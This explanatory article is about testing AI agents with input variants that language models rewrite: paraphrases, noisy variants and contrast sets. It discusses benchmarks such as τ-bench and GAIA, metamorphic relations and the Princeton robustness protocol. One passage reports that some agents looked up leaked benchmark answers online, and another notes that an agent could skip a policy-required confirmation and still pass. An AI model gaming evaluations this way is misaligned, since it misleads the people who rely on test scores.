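# Testing the robustness of AI agents with inputs rewritten by language models

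## What a counterfactual test input is

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps, using tools such as web search, a code interpreter or a company's database. Robustness testing measures how well an agent performs when its input changes. The tester makes a changed version (the variant) of an existing test input (the original), runs the agent on both and compares the results. A counterfactual test input is a variant that differs from its original in one controlled respect. It is used to test what would have happened otherwise, such as whether the agent would still have booked the right flight if the customer had asked in different words. If the results differ, the tester can, in principle, trace the difference to that one change. Testers used to write variants by hand or with fixed rules, but since the early 2020s they have increasingly used language models.

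### A customer-service task

Tests of this sort usually start from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a procedure for marking the results. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of customer-service tasks at an online shop and an airline. A second language model, the user simulator, plays the customer. In one shop task, it plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she has to choose. She prefers whichever saves her the most money, and she wants to hear both amounts. The return saves her $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, so the agent should process only the return.

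The agent never sees this brief. Its input has four parts: the request, which the simulated customer makes over several messages; the standing instructions, here the shop's policy; the tool descriptions, which give each tool's name and arguments; and the tools' results, such as an order record listing the bottle with its price and item number. Other benchmarks for conversational agents have a similar structure, according to *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), and a tester can alter any of the four parts. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures changes to the request separately from changes to the agent's surroundings. Replacing "cancel my subscription" with "end my plan" changes the request, while reordering the fields of a database record or renaming a tool's parameter changes the surroundings.

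Once the conversation is over, the grader marks the result right or wrong. In the Mei Davis task, the agent passes only if the final database matches the one that a correct return would leave and the agent's messages contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64". The agent is otherwise free to look up anything and word its replies in any way. This suits testing with variants, since a reworded request can lead to a different conversation and still end in the same database. However, Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could break the policy by issuing the return without asking the customer to confirm, and still pass.

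A benchmark's grader can also change between releases. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) reports that the March 2026 release of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, grades 112 of its 114 retail tasks with the database check plus written assertions that a language model judges, although only 40 of those tasks have any assertions. The original tasks can be faulty too. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench, reports that even after revision the English benchmark contains tasks that no agent can solve or that have no single fixed answer. Testers learn nothing about the effect of wording by rewording such tasks.

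### What should happen to the result

A variant is useful only once the tester has decided how the change should affect the result. If Mei Davis writes that she would like to send the bottle back and swap the bed and chair for the cheapest ones available, her message is a paraphrase of her original request, a variant meant to say the same thing in other words. The result should stay the same, as it should for a noisy variant, which contains typing errors, fragments or irrelevant text.

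Now suppose she says that she would prefer the exchange if she can have only one of the two, and everything else stays the same. The correct database now contains an exchange and no return, so the result should change in a known way. An agent that still processes the return fails because it has behaved exactly as before. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) contains 300 similar pairs of requests for an agent that runs simulations of a 5G mobile network. GPT-4 changed named settings in an operator's request and left the others alone. Some pairs change several settings at once, and for those a tester can check whether the outcome is right but cannot attribute a wrong outcome to one setting.

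Finally, suppose she leaves her preference out of the message, but the user simulator still knows it and can give it if the agent asks. The agent should explain that only one of the two is possible, give both figures and ask which she wants, after which it can still reach the correct result. *LHAW* (2026) stores each shortened request with the text removed from it and the questions an ideal agent would ask. In one case, a request for a job description for a newly graduated software engineer is shortened to a request for a job description, and the expected question is what type of description to write. After trial runs with agents, *LHAW* classified this variant as "benign" rather than "outcome-critical", which suggests that an agent does not always need to ask about missing information.

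One reason is that an agent can often find the missing detail somewhere else. *AM-Bench* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to draft six underspecified variants of each complete task. The instructions required the model to check tool names, descriptions, returned data and error messages along with the request, so that none of them revealed the missing information. The authors then reviewed the drafts.

Whichever result the tester expects, the comparison assumes that any difference in the output comes from the edited attribute. *Compared to What?* (2026) finds this assumption in older tests of social bias, which pair two prompts that differ only in, say, the gender of a person. The assumption can fail if the edit also changed something else, such as length or tone, and *Compared to What?* proposes baseline comparisons to catch this. It can also fail if the agent varies from run to run. When Yao and colleagues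 ran GPT-4o on their retail tasks in 2024, it solved about 61% on a single try, but the chance that it would solve the same, unchanged task eight times out of eight was only about 25%. A tester who ran each original and each variant once would have found plenty of differences that the variants did not cause.

### Testing without an answer key

Working out the right answer for Mei Davis in advance took some work. Yao and colleagues drafted a brief for the simulated customer, ran an agent on it, read the transcript, removed any ambiguity they found and repeated the process. They then ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected the ones that agents rarely solved. Nobody can do this for every request that customers might send, or every way of wording it.

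A test oracle is a mechanism that decides whether an output is correct, and software engineers call the lack of one the oracle problem. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) explains why this problem is severe for software built on language models. Failures are sparse and depend on phrasing, so testers may need millions of inputs to be confident in the software, far more than anyone can pay people to label. Many requests also have several acceptable answers, and labellers may disagree about them. Finally, a team that adapts a ready-made model never had to collect labelled examples for training, so it has none to reuse for testing.

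A metamorphic relation gets around the problem. It is a rule that if two inputs are related in a stated way, their outputs must be related in a stated way. Terragni's smallest example is squaring. A number and its negative have the same square, so a program that returns different values for the two is broken, and the tester knows this without working out either square. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, give the general form as an implication:

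Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), with n ≥ 2

Here f is the system under test, Rᵢ is a relation between the inputs and Rₒ is a relation between the outputs. The test reports a fault when Rᵢ holds and Rₒ does not. For a paraphrase, Rᵢ is "x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁" and Rₒ is "f(x₁) = f(x₂)". In one test, GPT-4 had to judge whether a statement followed from a given sentence. It answered "neutral" (neither follows nor contradicts) for the original and "entailment" (follows) for a paraphrase. Even without an answer key, we can tell that at least one of those answers was wrong.

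To test an agent, the tester must first decide when two outputs count as equal, because two good conversations can differ in wording. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) introduces "action metamorphic relations", which compare the state the agent leaves behind. Two task descriptions form a pair if both should lead to the same end state, such as the same booked meeting, whatever the agent did or wrote on the way. For Mei Davis, x₁ is her original message, x₂ is the reworded one, and f(x) is the shop's database after the conversation. Both conversations must use the same policy and tools and start from the same stored orders. If the agent returns the bottle after x₁ and exchanges the chair after x₂, the relation fails. There are still few such rules for agents. Terragni lists new ones among the open research problems and suggests, as an example, that changing the order in which a system calls several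 agents should not, under well-defined constraints, alter the final answer.

A violation shows that at least one of the two results is wrong, but not which one. If there is no violation, both results could still be wrong, since an agent that wrongly exchanges the chair both times satisfies the relation. When the original input comes from a benchmark, the grader can mark the variant directly, because the benchmark supplies an expected database for the original and a paraphrase should lead to the same one.

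In either setting, Rᵢ has to be true. If the supposed paraphrase has lost the clause about saving the most money, the agent may reasonably choose the exchange, and the test produces a false alarm, which is a failure caused by a bad variant or bad grading rather than by the agent.

### From hand edits to language models

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) pointed out in *Metamorphic Testing* that testers studied the tests a program failed but ignored the ones it passed, which could be used to create new tests. One example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network the answer is hard to check, but the distance from a to c must equal the distance from c to a. They showed a faulty program that overwrote a stored distance without checking whether the new one was shorter. It returned 34 for a trip from c to a, which looks plausible. Running the trip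 backwards, and again as two separate legs, exposes the mistake. They add that reversing the trip doesn't help where connections run only one way. The tester has to know the subject well enough to tell when a relation holds, even when the relation is that two sentences mean the same thing.

Language researchers arrived at related ideas in a different way. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to edit negative film reviews to make them positive, and positive ones to make them negative, without unnecessary changes. One classifier, trained on the original reviews, got 79.3% of the originals right but 55.7% of the edited ones. It had evidently learned to rely on words that were merely correlated with praise or blame. The edits took about five minutes per review, and the whole collection, which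 also included pairs of sentences, cost $10,778.14.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, wanted experts to do the editing. A contrast set is a group of slightly edited versions of one test item, most of which have a different right answer from the original. Across ten datasets, models did worse on the contrast sets than on the originals, by up to 25%. The experts edited without looking at any model's mistakes, whereas a tester searching for adversarial variants chooses the ones that make a model or agent fail. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues doubted that a program could replace the experts, because a program that can edit a text so that its right answer changes must, in most cases, already be able to do the task.

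The word "counterfactual" has a narrower meaning in part of this literature. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the smallest edit that makes a given model predict a different class, so whether a text counts depends on the model. The broader sense is more useful for testing agents because it also covers edits that should not change the agent's behavior.

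*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought metamorphic relations to language testing in an organised form with CheckList, a method and software tool. CheckList includes two kinds of test that need no labelled data. Invariance tests check that the output stays the same after a harmless change, and directional expectation tests check that it shifts in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet at an airline should not make the tweet's sentiment more positive. Google's commercial sentiment model failed 34.6% of the tests that added negative phrases like this one and 10.2% of those that swapped two neighbouring letters. CheckList has no equivalent of the clarifying question, because a classifier cannot ask one.

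CheckList produced texts in bulk by filling slots in templates from word lists. A small language model could suggest more fillers, but for the gap in "I really ___ the flight" it suggested "regret" along with "enjoyed", "liked" and "loved", so a person had to sort them. Guichard, Ruane and colleagues (2019) had the same problem in *Assessing the Robustness of Conversational Agents using Paraphrases*, where they tested chatbots by replacing one word at a time with a synonym from a dictionary database. Many words have several senses, so many replacements were nonsense, and they combined six scoring methods to filter those out. They still preferred rules to a learned paraphraser, partly because they wanted to trace each misunderstanding to the word that caused it.

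Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), in *Polyjuice*, trained a generator, a language model that writes the variants. They started with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and trained it further on 186,451 pairs of related sentences. The user supplies a sentence and can also specify the type of change with a code (negation, deletion, a swap of phrases) and mark where the change may fall with blanks. For example, "It is great for kids" can become "It is not great for kids" or "It is great for no one". People then only had to label the results, which took around 70% less effort than writing them. Labels were still needed because the code controlled the form of the edit but not its effect on the right answer. Depending on the task, 40% to 63% of the generated sentences had the same right answer as their originals.

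General-purpose models soon replaced specialised ones. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) compared a general-purpose model with Polyjuice and found leftover placeholder words in some of Polyjuice's outputs. By 2024, Wang and colleagues treated plain prompting of a large model as one of four families of methods. In *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reviewed 93 studies that combine metamorphic testing with language models. In 34 of them, the language model helps the tester.

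A general model can rewrite a whole message, whereas a template only fills a slot. It can also use context. Given Mei Davis's order and the shop's policy, it can correctly call the bottle "the blue steel one", which no synonym list could do. It can do this for every task in a benchmark without anyone writing new rules. Much of the objection that Gardner and colleagues raised no longer applies, because current models can do many of the tasks whose inputs they edit.

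Rewriting with a language model gives the tester less control over what changes. With a template, the tester knows exactly which word is different, whereas a model asked for a rewording may change the order, tone and level of detail. It might also replace "cheapest" with "cheaper", which in the Mei Davis task is a different request. Better generators have not solved this problem. Cho and colleagues found that false alarms persisted even when a language model did the rewriting.

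## What a variant must keep and what it may change

Testers usually ask for variants that "keep the meaning". The phrase covers at least five requirements: the correct result, the information in the request, the constraints and how firmly the customer holds them, the amount of work left to the agent, and solvability, which means that the agent can still reach a correct result. These requirements often hold or fail together, but checking one is not enough to confirm the rest. Each change to Mei Davis's request in this table breaks one requirement and leaves something else intact.

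| Requirement | A change that breaks it | What stays intact |
|---|---|---|
| Same correct result | She would rather have the exchange if she can have only one of the two | The items, the shop's policy and solvability |
| Same information | She writes "the bed and the chair" without saying which kind | The result, because the order record lists both |
| Same constraints, equally firm | She will accept only the larger saving, where before she preferred it | The result, because the larger saving is available |
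| Same work for the agent | She mentions that returning the bottle saves more | The result and the constraints |
| Solvability | She mistypes the only order number she gives, and the user simulator cannot correct it | Her intention, which any human reader would understand |

The middle three changes leave the expected database unchanged, so a tester who only checks that the stored answer is still right will accept them all. This can be harmless, as when the word "office" is left out and the agent has to check the order. Telling the agent that the return saves more is worse, because the agent no longer has to compare the two savings, which is much of what makes the task difficult.

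Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out similar requirements as rules in *Same Task, Different Statement*. They restated maths, logic and programming problems to test whether language models solve them better in another form. Under their rules, a rewrite must keep every quantity, unit, relation and assumption, and may not drop, weaken, add or replace a constraint. It must ask for an answer of the same type, precision and format, and may not include intermediate results that the solver would have to work out.

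A variant must ask for the same precision as the original, a rule that is easy to overlook. The grader for Mei Davis's task accepts only the exact amounts. If a paraphrase asks roughly how much she would save each way, a sensible agent will answer "about $54" and "about $42" and be marked wrong.

### Two published examples

Rabanser and colleagues print two tasks with five rewordings by GPT-4o as examples of variations that preserve the exact meaning, but three of the five change something in the original task. They do not comment on these differences, and five examples cannot show how common such faults are among all their variants.

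GAIA is a benchmark of questions that a general assistant answers with web searches, files and code. One task asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, according to the most recent census. The agent has to identify France, then Paris, and then find the figure. One rewording mentions France at the start and then asks "whats the population of paris according to recent census data", which removes the first two steps. The correct answer is the same, so GAIA's grader, which compares the agent's answer with a stored one, does not detect the change.

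Any current model can identify the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, so the loss hardly matters here. In a question where the hard part is identifying the city, the same kind of rewording would remove most of the difficulty. An agent could then fail the original and pass the variant, which would make it look more robust than it is. The rewording also changes "most recent" to "recent". Read strictly, the new wording allows a figure from an older census, which the grader would reject.

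Another rewording refers to "the capital city where eiffel tower is". It leaves out the country, so it works only because the tower happens to be in the capital. With the Sagrada Família instead, the original question would lead to Madrid, but the rewording would fail because the church is in Barcelona, which is not Spain's capital. The remaining version, "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?", followed by a note about the census, is as clipped and informal as the other two but keeps all the information in the original question.

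In the other task, from τ-bench's airline domain, a customer wants a one-way economy flight from New York to Seattle. The customer "would like to depart after 11 AM" and has "3 checked bags". In one rewording, the customer mentions "a few bags with me", three in total, and asks for "nothing before 11 AM please".

Bags that a traveller has "with me" could well be cabin bags. If an agent therefore books no checked bags, but the expected booking contains three, the grader raises a false alarm by marking a reasonable reading wrong. The agent could ask the user, but that helps only if the user simulator still has the original brief.

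The rewording turns the preferred departure time into a requirement. If there are plenty of economy seats in the afternoon, both versions lead to the same booking. But if the only economy seat leaves at ten, the original lets the agent offer it and the rewording rules it out. A tester therefore has to check the database as well as the two texts to know whether the change matters. The rewording also weakens the preference for economy to "economy is fine", and it broadens what the user declines to "any add-ons like insurance", which an agent might take to include paid baggage.

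GPT-4o's other version of this request has no serious problems of this kind. The customer is "checking 3 bags" and would "prefer not to leave super early". In fairness, the flight examples come from a setting that Rabanser and colleagues call "strong", and their main results use the more informal style of the Eiffel Tower examples.

The strength of an opinion is hard to hold fixed, even when the model is told to preserve it. In *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), a language model had to add or remove negations in product reviews while keeping every fact and the strength of the opinion. The paper warns that removing a negation can still sharpen the opinion, as when "not good" becomes the harsher "bad".

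### How strict the standard should be

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) alters existing test questions with typing errors, stray spaces, extra context and paraphrasing. It counts a change as preserving the meaning if the expected answer stays the same and the question keeps all the information needed to answer it. This allows changes of style or formality. It also allows changes that make a model process the text quite differently, such as a typing error that breaks a word into unfamiliar pieces, because a user would still expect the same answer. The few variants that failed the criterion included some in which an edit had broken up the phrase "greater than".

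The criterion forbids removing needed information but allows adding it, so the Eiffel Tower question that names Paris passes. This may affect Romanou and colleagues' results. Paraphrases lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points or less for seven of the eight models in their main comparison, much less than typing errors did. They offer two explanations. The models may handle rewording well, or a language model's paraphrase may be easier to answer than the original because it standardises the language.

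*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses a stricter standard. The original and new questions must entail each other and have the same correct answer. The new question may not omit key details, add irrelevant ones or assume knowledge that the original does not. The Paris question fails because it assumes such knowledge, and the flight request with "nothing before 11 AM" fails because the original does not entail it.

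The strict standard is better for paraphrases when the tester wants to attribute a failure to the wording alone. It is also safer when a program searches for adversarial variants, since a search that rewards failures will tend to find variants that only a loose standard would allow. But it rules out many noisy variants, because they add irrelevant information by design, as when a customer complains about the weather before asking for a refund. The task-centred criterion is better for testing how an agent will cope with real customers, who ramble and leave out words. For agents, it must also require that the constraints stay equally firm and that the variant not contain any of the work the agent is supposed to do.

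Neither standard makes a variant as difficult as the original, and a tester shouldn't want that, because the test is supposed to measure changes in difficulty caused by wording. Zhang and colleagues found that these changes can be large. Eight models solved between 43.7% and 63.6% of 1,064 problems in their original form. They solved between 80.0% and 86.4% when the researchers counted the best of several permitted rewrites of each problem, chosen after seeing the results. Choosing this way inflates the scores, but extra attempts at the original problems, or free paraphrases, produced much smaller gains. Rewriting can also lower accuracy, which fell by 5.6% on the rewritten problems when GPT-4o chose the type of rewrite from the problem text alone.

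Some of these rewrites list the subgoals of a problem without solving them. Under the same rules, a variant of the Eiffel Tower question could tell the agent to find the country first and then its capital, but it could not mention Paris. I think listing subgoals is a borderline case for agents, because testers often want to measure planning too.

### Variants with a different right answer

A program that gives the same output for every input passes every paraphrase test that only compares outputs. Checking the outputs against an answer key doesn't always expose this kind of flaw. For example, an agent that always processes the return when a customer can have either a return or an exchange passes Mei Davis's original task and every paraphrase of it. It fails only when she says she prefers the exchange.

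Training can produce this kind of insensitivity. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (2026) examines neural networks that solve problems about graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. During training, every extra piece attached to a graph left the answer unchanged. A model can do well in such training by responding less to anything attached, including attachments that do change the answer. In at least one setting, testing with answer-changing edits inside the original graph showed no loss of sensitivity. The paper concludes that answer-changing edits should have the same form as the harmless ones. In the Mei Davis example, a tester who adds a remark about her dog to one variant should add a remark to another saying that she has changed her mind about the bottle.

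Some evaluations already pair the two kinds of variant. *SCORE* (2026) tests a system that answers questions about hazards from retrieved documents. It paraphrases each question, which should leave the answer similar, then changes the hazard or the location, which should produce a different answer. The second check is fairly weak, since a different answer can still be wrong.

*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports stability under paraphrase and sensitivity to changed meaning as separate numbers. The models score how well a caption c fits an image I, written s(I, c). The invariance error is the average of |s(I, c) − s(I, c′)| over paraphrases c′. The positive rate is the share of cases in which s(I, c) > s(I, c†), where c† is a caption with a wrong object, colour or number. A model that gave every caption the same score would have the worst possible positive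 rate, zero, but its invariance error would also be zero, which would make it look excellent if that were the only number reported.

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, tested answer-changing variants of programming tasks. They took 50 problems from LeetCode, a site with practice questions for programmers, and had Claude Sonnet 4 swap single decisive words, such as "max" for "min", in up to ten successive steps. Six models from 2025 then wrote code for the changed problems, and the researchers ran it against the tests for the original ones. In 46% of cases the code passed, which meant that the model had solved the original problem instead of the changed one. The models also passed about 85% of the time when 90% of the description had been removed, by the paper's count, which suggests that they recognised well-known problems from what remained.

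The remaining 54% overstates how often the models adapted, because code that fails the old tests does not necessarily solve the new problem, and the models failed around 8% to 15% of the unchanged problems anyway. The variants could also contradict themselves. Ismailov and Asanova removed each problem's worked examples so that these would not clash with the edits, but they kept the original function name in half of the set-ups. If the name still refers to a maximum and the text asks for a minimum, it isn't obvious which the model should follow. With a neutral name, the share of code that passed the old tests fell to 34%, which is a fairer figure but still high.

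A variant that changes the correct answer must change it everywhere it is implied, and the agent must still be able to reach the new answer. The survey by Wang and colleagues lists a similar rule for questions edited by hand, which must still be answerable from the given text.

### Model-written contrast sets

When a variant changes the right answer, the tester also has to know the new one, which was difficult in early work with language models. In *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to edit texts so that their labels changed, and judged the edits by whether they helped to train smaller models. The edits helped most on tasks GPT-3.5 was good at. It was about 93% accurate at recognising sentiment, and its edits raised the smaller models' accuracy on that task by about 11 points. On a hard dataset about relations between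 named things, it scored 22% and its edits made the smaller models worse. In one case it changed a flight departing from an airport to one arriving there, but labelled the relation the wrong way round.

In *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation*, Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2024) proposed FIZLE, a method that needs no examples or extra training. They tested classifiers built on DistilBERT, a small language model. The classifiers sorted film reviews by sentiment, news articles by topic, and pairs of sentences by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. To produce contrast sets, the researchers gave the generator a text with its correct label and instructed it to make the text more challenging with minimal changes, while keeping the label the same. FIZLE's contrast sets thus kept the correct answer, whereas most of those that Gardner and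 colleagues had experts write changed it. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in percent.

| Test texts | Film reviews | Sentence pairs | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 93.35 | 86.25 | 94.60 |
| Edited by Llama 2 13B | 84.76 | 48.60 | 93.50 |
| Edited by GPT-3.5 | 88.82 | 57.42 | 93.42 |
| Edited by GPT-4 | 92.65 | 73.01 | 94.00 |
| Edited by GPT-4o | 95.40 | 80.61 | 95.20 |

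Nobody checked the labels on GPT-3.5's sentence pairs, so the drop to 57.42% may not reflect a weakness in the classifier. If GPT-3.5 accidentally edited a pair so that the second sentence no longer followed from the first, a classifier that noticed would be marked wrong for a correct answer. GPT-4o's edits look easier, perhaps because GPT-4o made fewer such mistakes, or perhaps because it barely made the texts harder. Bhattacharjee and colleagues lean towards the second explanation and suggest that sets on which the classifier does better than on the originals may be too easy to be useful. They kept the labels fixed because they could not easily confirm without human annotators that an edit had changed one, but confirming that a label has stayed the same also takes a human reader.

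FIZLE has a second part, meant to explain a classifier's decisions, in which the generator tries to change the label. The score is the share of edits that change the classifier's label. With GPT-4o as generator and the simpler of two prompts, it was 99.57% for film reviews and 79.39% for sentence pairs. This score is reasonable for explaining a classifier but backwards for testing one. A tester wants edits that change the right answer but not the classifier's answer, since those are the classifier's mistakes, and this score counts them all as failed edits.

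Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, had 90 people label edits that FIZLE produced with five newer or similar generators. People saw a changed sentiment in only 42% to 67% of the edited short film-review sentences, but they saw a changed label in all of the edited sentence pairs. With Llama 3 8B as generator, the original study's classifier had registered a change in at most 62% of edited pairs. The samples differ, and the annotators agreed with each other only moderately, so some of the changes they saw may be disagreements about the original label. Still, the gap is too wide to treat a classifier's labels as correct. Language models used as judges were not accurate enough either, since even the best was off by about 23 points on average.

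Later work has mostly made more edits, or more effective ones. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) used Gemini to write 3,000 label-changing sentence pairs and reports that a hand check of a tenth of them was satisfactory. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) sends each unsuccessful edit back to the generator with feedback until the tested classifier changes its label or the attempts run out. On news articles, with Llama 3.3 70B as generator, this raised the rate of changed labels from 41.6% with FIZLE to as much as 97.5%, although the edited articles resembled the originals less. Success still means that the classifier's label changed, so the method doesn't supply the correct labels a tester needs.

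Agent benchmarks have the advantage that a tester can work out the new expected result after changing a task. If the tester changes Mei Davis's preference in the brief, they can carry out the correct exchange on a copy of the shop's database to get the new expected state, then read the new amounts off the order. The tester must then check that the new state differs from the old one. For example, changing a flight request from "after 11 AM" to "after noon" leaves the expected state the same if the best flight leaves at 2 PM, so an agent that ignored the new time would still pass.

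## How a language model is prompted to write paraphrases and noise

To make variants in bulk, a tester sends the generator each original with instructions, then cleans and stores the replies. The tester controls the result mostly through decisions made before the generator runs.

### From a request to a stored set

The tester first chooses which text may change. In Mei Davis's case, only her message to the shop may change, while the policy and the order record stay the same. For multiple-choice questions, *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) lets the generator rewrite only the question, so the stored answer still refers to the same option.

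The prompt then specifies what kind of change is allowed. "Rephrase this" leaves that to the generator. A narrower instruction might ask for different verbs in the same sentence order, or for the same message as someone in a hurry would type it.

The tester then lists what the rewritten input must keep. For Mei Davis, the list would include the three items, which one she wants to return and which to exchange, the word "cheapest", her preference for the larger saving, and her wish to hear both exact amounts. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) gives its generator such a list for maths problems, which resembles Zhang and colleagues' rules and also requires all numbers and formulas to be copied exactly. *Does Continual Imitation Learning Remain Grounded?* (2026) splits each robot instruction into an action, an object, a relation, a target and an attribute,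 all of which a paraphrase must keep. The tester can later check the output against the same list.

A language model picks its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely word, and higher values give more varied text. Some rewrites will be bad, so testers usually ask for several. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), Claude Opus 5 wrote 2,000 candidate robot instructions in batches of ten. Automatic checks rejected 118 of them, and the researchers kept seven from each batch. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gets variety in another way, by drawing one of seven differently worded prompts for each question.

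The replies then need cleaning, because models add introductions, quotation marks and bullets. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring* strips these and keeps the first question it finds. It rejects empty replies, exact copies and anything that doesn't end in a question mark. It retries failures with a stricter prompt and, if that fails too, rewrites the question using a fixed set of rules. Keeping the first question works for tidy exam questions but could ruin a messy request. One of GPT-4o's Eiffel Tower rewordings has "hey so the eiffel tower is in france right?" before the question about the population. The rule would keep the first question and discard the second, which is the actual task.

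Finally, the tester stores the variants so that every agent gets the same ones. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) prepared three rewrites for each of 108 message templates and read them from a file during the tests. The variants need to be stored even if the temperature is set to zero, because a hosted model can still give different replies to the same prompt. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to causes such as rounding in parallel computation and server load. Keeping the raw replies and the settings, as *Does Continual Imitation Learning Remain Grounded?* does, also lets other researchers see what the cleaning removed.

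Testers also try not to use the tested model to generate its own inputs, because it may perform better on its own phrasing. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness* always uses a generator and a tested model from different model families.

### The Princeton protocol

The most detailed published protocol for agents comes from the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton. They used 165 tasks from GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, excluding 24 other airline tasks in which other researchers had found errors. They had GPT-4o write five variants of each task. Four rewriting styles were available, each with its own system prompt and temperature.

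| Style | Temperature | What GPT-4o may do |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.7 | Swap synonyms, change formality or voice, restructure slightly |
| Medium | 0.8 | Reorder information, restructure sentences, shift perspective |
| Strong | 0.9 | Rewrite conversationally, leave information implicit, write as a particular kind of person |
| Naturalistic | 0.9 | Imitate real typing, with typos, abbreviations, fragments and uneven capitals |

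The temperature rises with the amount of change permitted, so either could cause a difference between mild and strong variants. The main results use the naturalistic style. Its prompt suggests lowercase text, abbreviations such as "pls" and "w/", self-corrections, hedges like "I think", asides, missing articles and minor typos. An instruction in capitals requires the variant to preserve all the original information, but the prompt doesn't list that information for each task.

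In τ-bench, a simulated customer who opens in slang should stay informal, so Rabanser and colleagues add a style instruction to the user simulator's prompt. For the strong style, it tells the simulator to use contractions, informal expressions and the occasional "um" or "basically" while still giving all the necessary information. This makes the conversation more coherent. But the simulator writes its later messages afresh each time, so even two agents that start from the same stored variant will not receive exactly the same messages.

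After generation, the researchers removed leftover formatting and dropped any variant shorter than 10 characters. The paper describes no other filter. It states that all the variations preserve the exact meaning, but reports no check of this by people, a judge model or a similarity measure. The length filter catches an empty or badly truncated reply, but it would let through a variant that omits a constraint or a polite refusal, which is usually longer than 10 characters.

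The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The prompt-robustness score is an agent's accuracy on the variants divided by its accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the online table of results, scores across both benchmarks range from 0.76 to 0.96. High accuracy did not guarantee a high score. The most accurate agent solved 80.0% of tasks and scored 0.90, while an agent that solved 50.3% scored 0.96.

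Most agents came closer to 1 when the researchers simulated tool failures or reformatted the data and tools. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical faults but not with a change of wording. But the tests may simply differ in severity. The published code injects a fault into 20% of tool calls, then retries each failed call up to three times, with a higher chance of success each time. By my arithmetic, the agent sees a failure in only about 2% of calls, whereas a naturalistic variant may change every word.

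Wording mattered more on GAIA than on τ-bench, where most of the leading models lost little accuracy. Princeton's *Robustness on GAIA* page lists 12 agents with scores from 0.60 to 0.94. The lowest-scoring agent solved 34.7% of the original questions, so it must have solved about 21% of the variants. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's small set of tools limits the damage a misreading can do, while a GAIA agent that misreads a question may run an entirely different web search. Another likely reason is that an airline customer can correct a misunderstanding, while a GAIA agent has nobody to ask. Older, smaller models could do badly on τ-bench too. Princeton's *Claude 3.5 Haiku* page reports a score of 0.737 there, a fall from about 42% of tasks solved to 31%, although 26 tasks is a small sample.

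Faulty variants probably don't account for most of the accuracy lost on GAIA, at least for the weakest agents. Every agent got the same stored variants, and the best agent kept 94% of its accuracy, so few variants can have been impossible to solve. But a vague variant may hurt a weak agent more than a strong one, and a variant that gives away a step raises the score. GAIA's answers had also leaked. Some agents went straight to online copies of the benchmark, and an agent that looks up the answer will seem robust to any wording. Princeton blocked the leaks it found before producing the final results. I trust the broad differences between agents more than the exact scores.

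A developer also can't tell from the scores what to fix, because a naturalistic variant can contain a typo, a missing article, an abbreviation and a new word order at once, and any of them might have caused the failure.

### Free and controlled paraphrasing

A prompt can limit the generator to one type of change at a time. AUGMENT, the framework introduced in *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025), does this for five types. Each prompt contains a rule, an example and a ban on other edits. With the preposition prompt, for instance, the generator must not replace any other words with synonyms, and must return the sentence unchanged if no preposition can be swapped safely. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 each wrote up to five candidates per text at temperature zero, listing the best first.

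People then judged 4,452 candidates. A candidate was valid if it followed the rule, kept the meaning and sounded natural. The last two columns give the percentage of valid candidates.

| Type | Example | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositions | "Results of the competition" → "Results for the competition" | 82.2 | 65.0 |
| Synonyms | "Google bought YouTube" → "Google acquired YouTube" | 76.7 | 62.3 |
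| Voice | "Pat loves Chris" → "Chris is loved by Pat" | 33.4 | 38.5 |
| Formal register | "I got your email" → "I have received your email" | 92.1 | 88.7 |
| African American English | "They are walking too fast" → "They walking too fast" | 71.9 | 75.8 |

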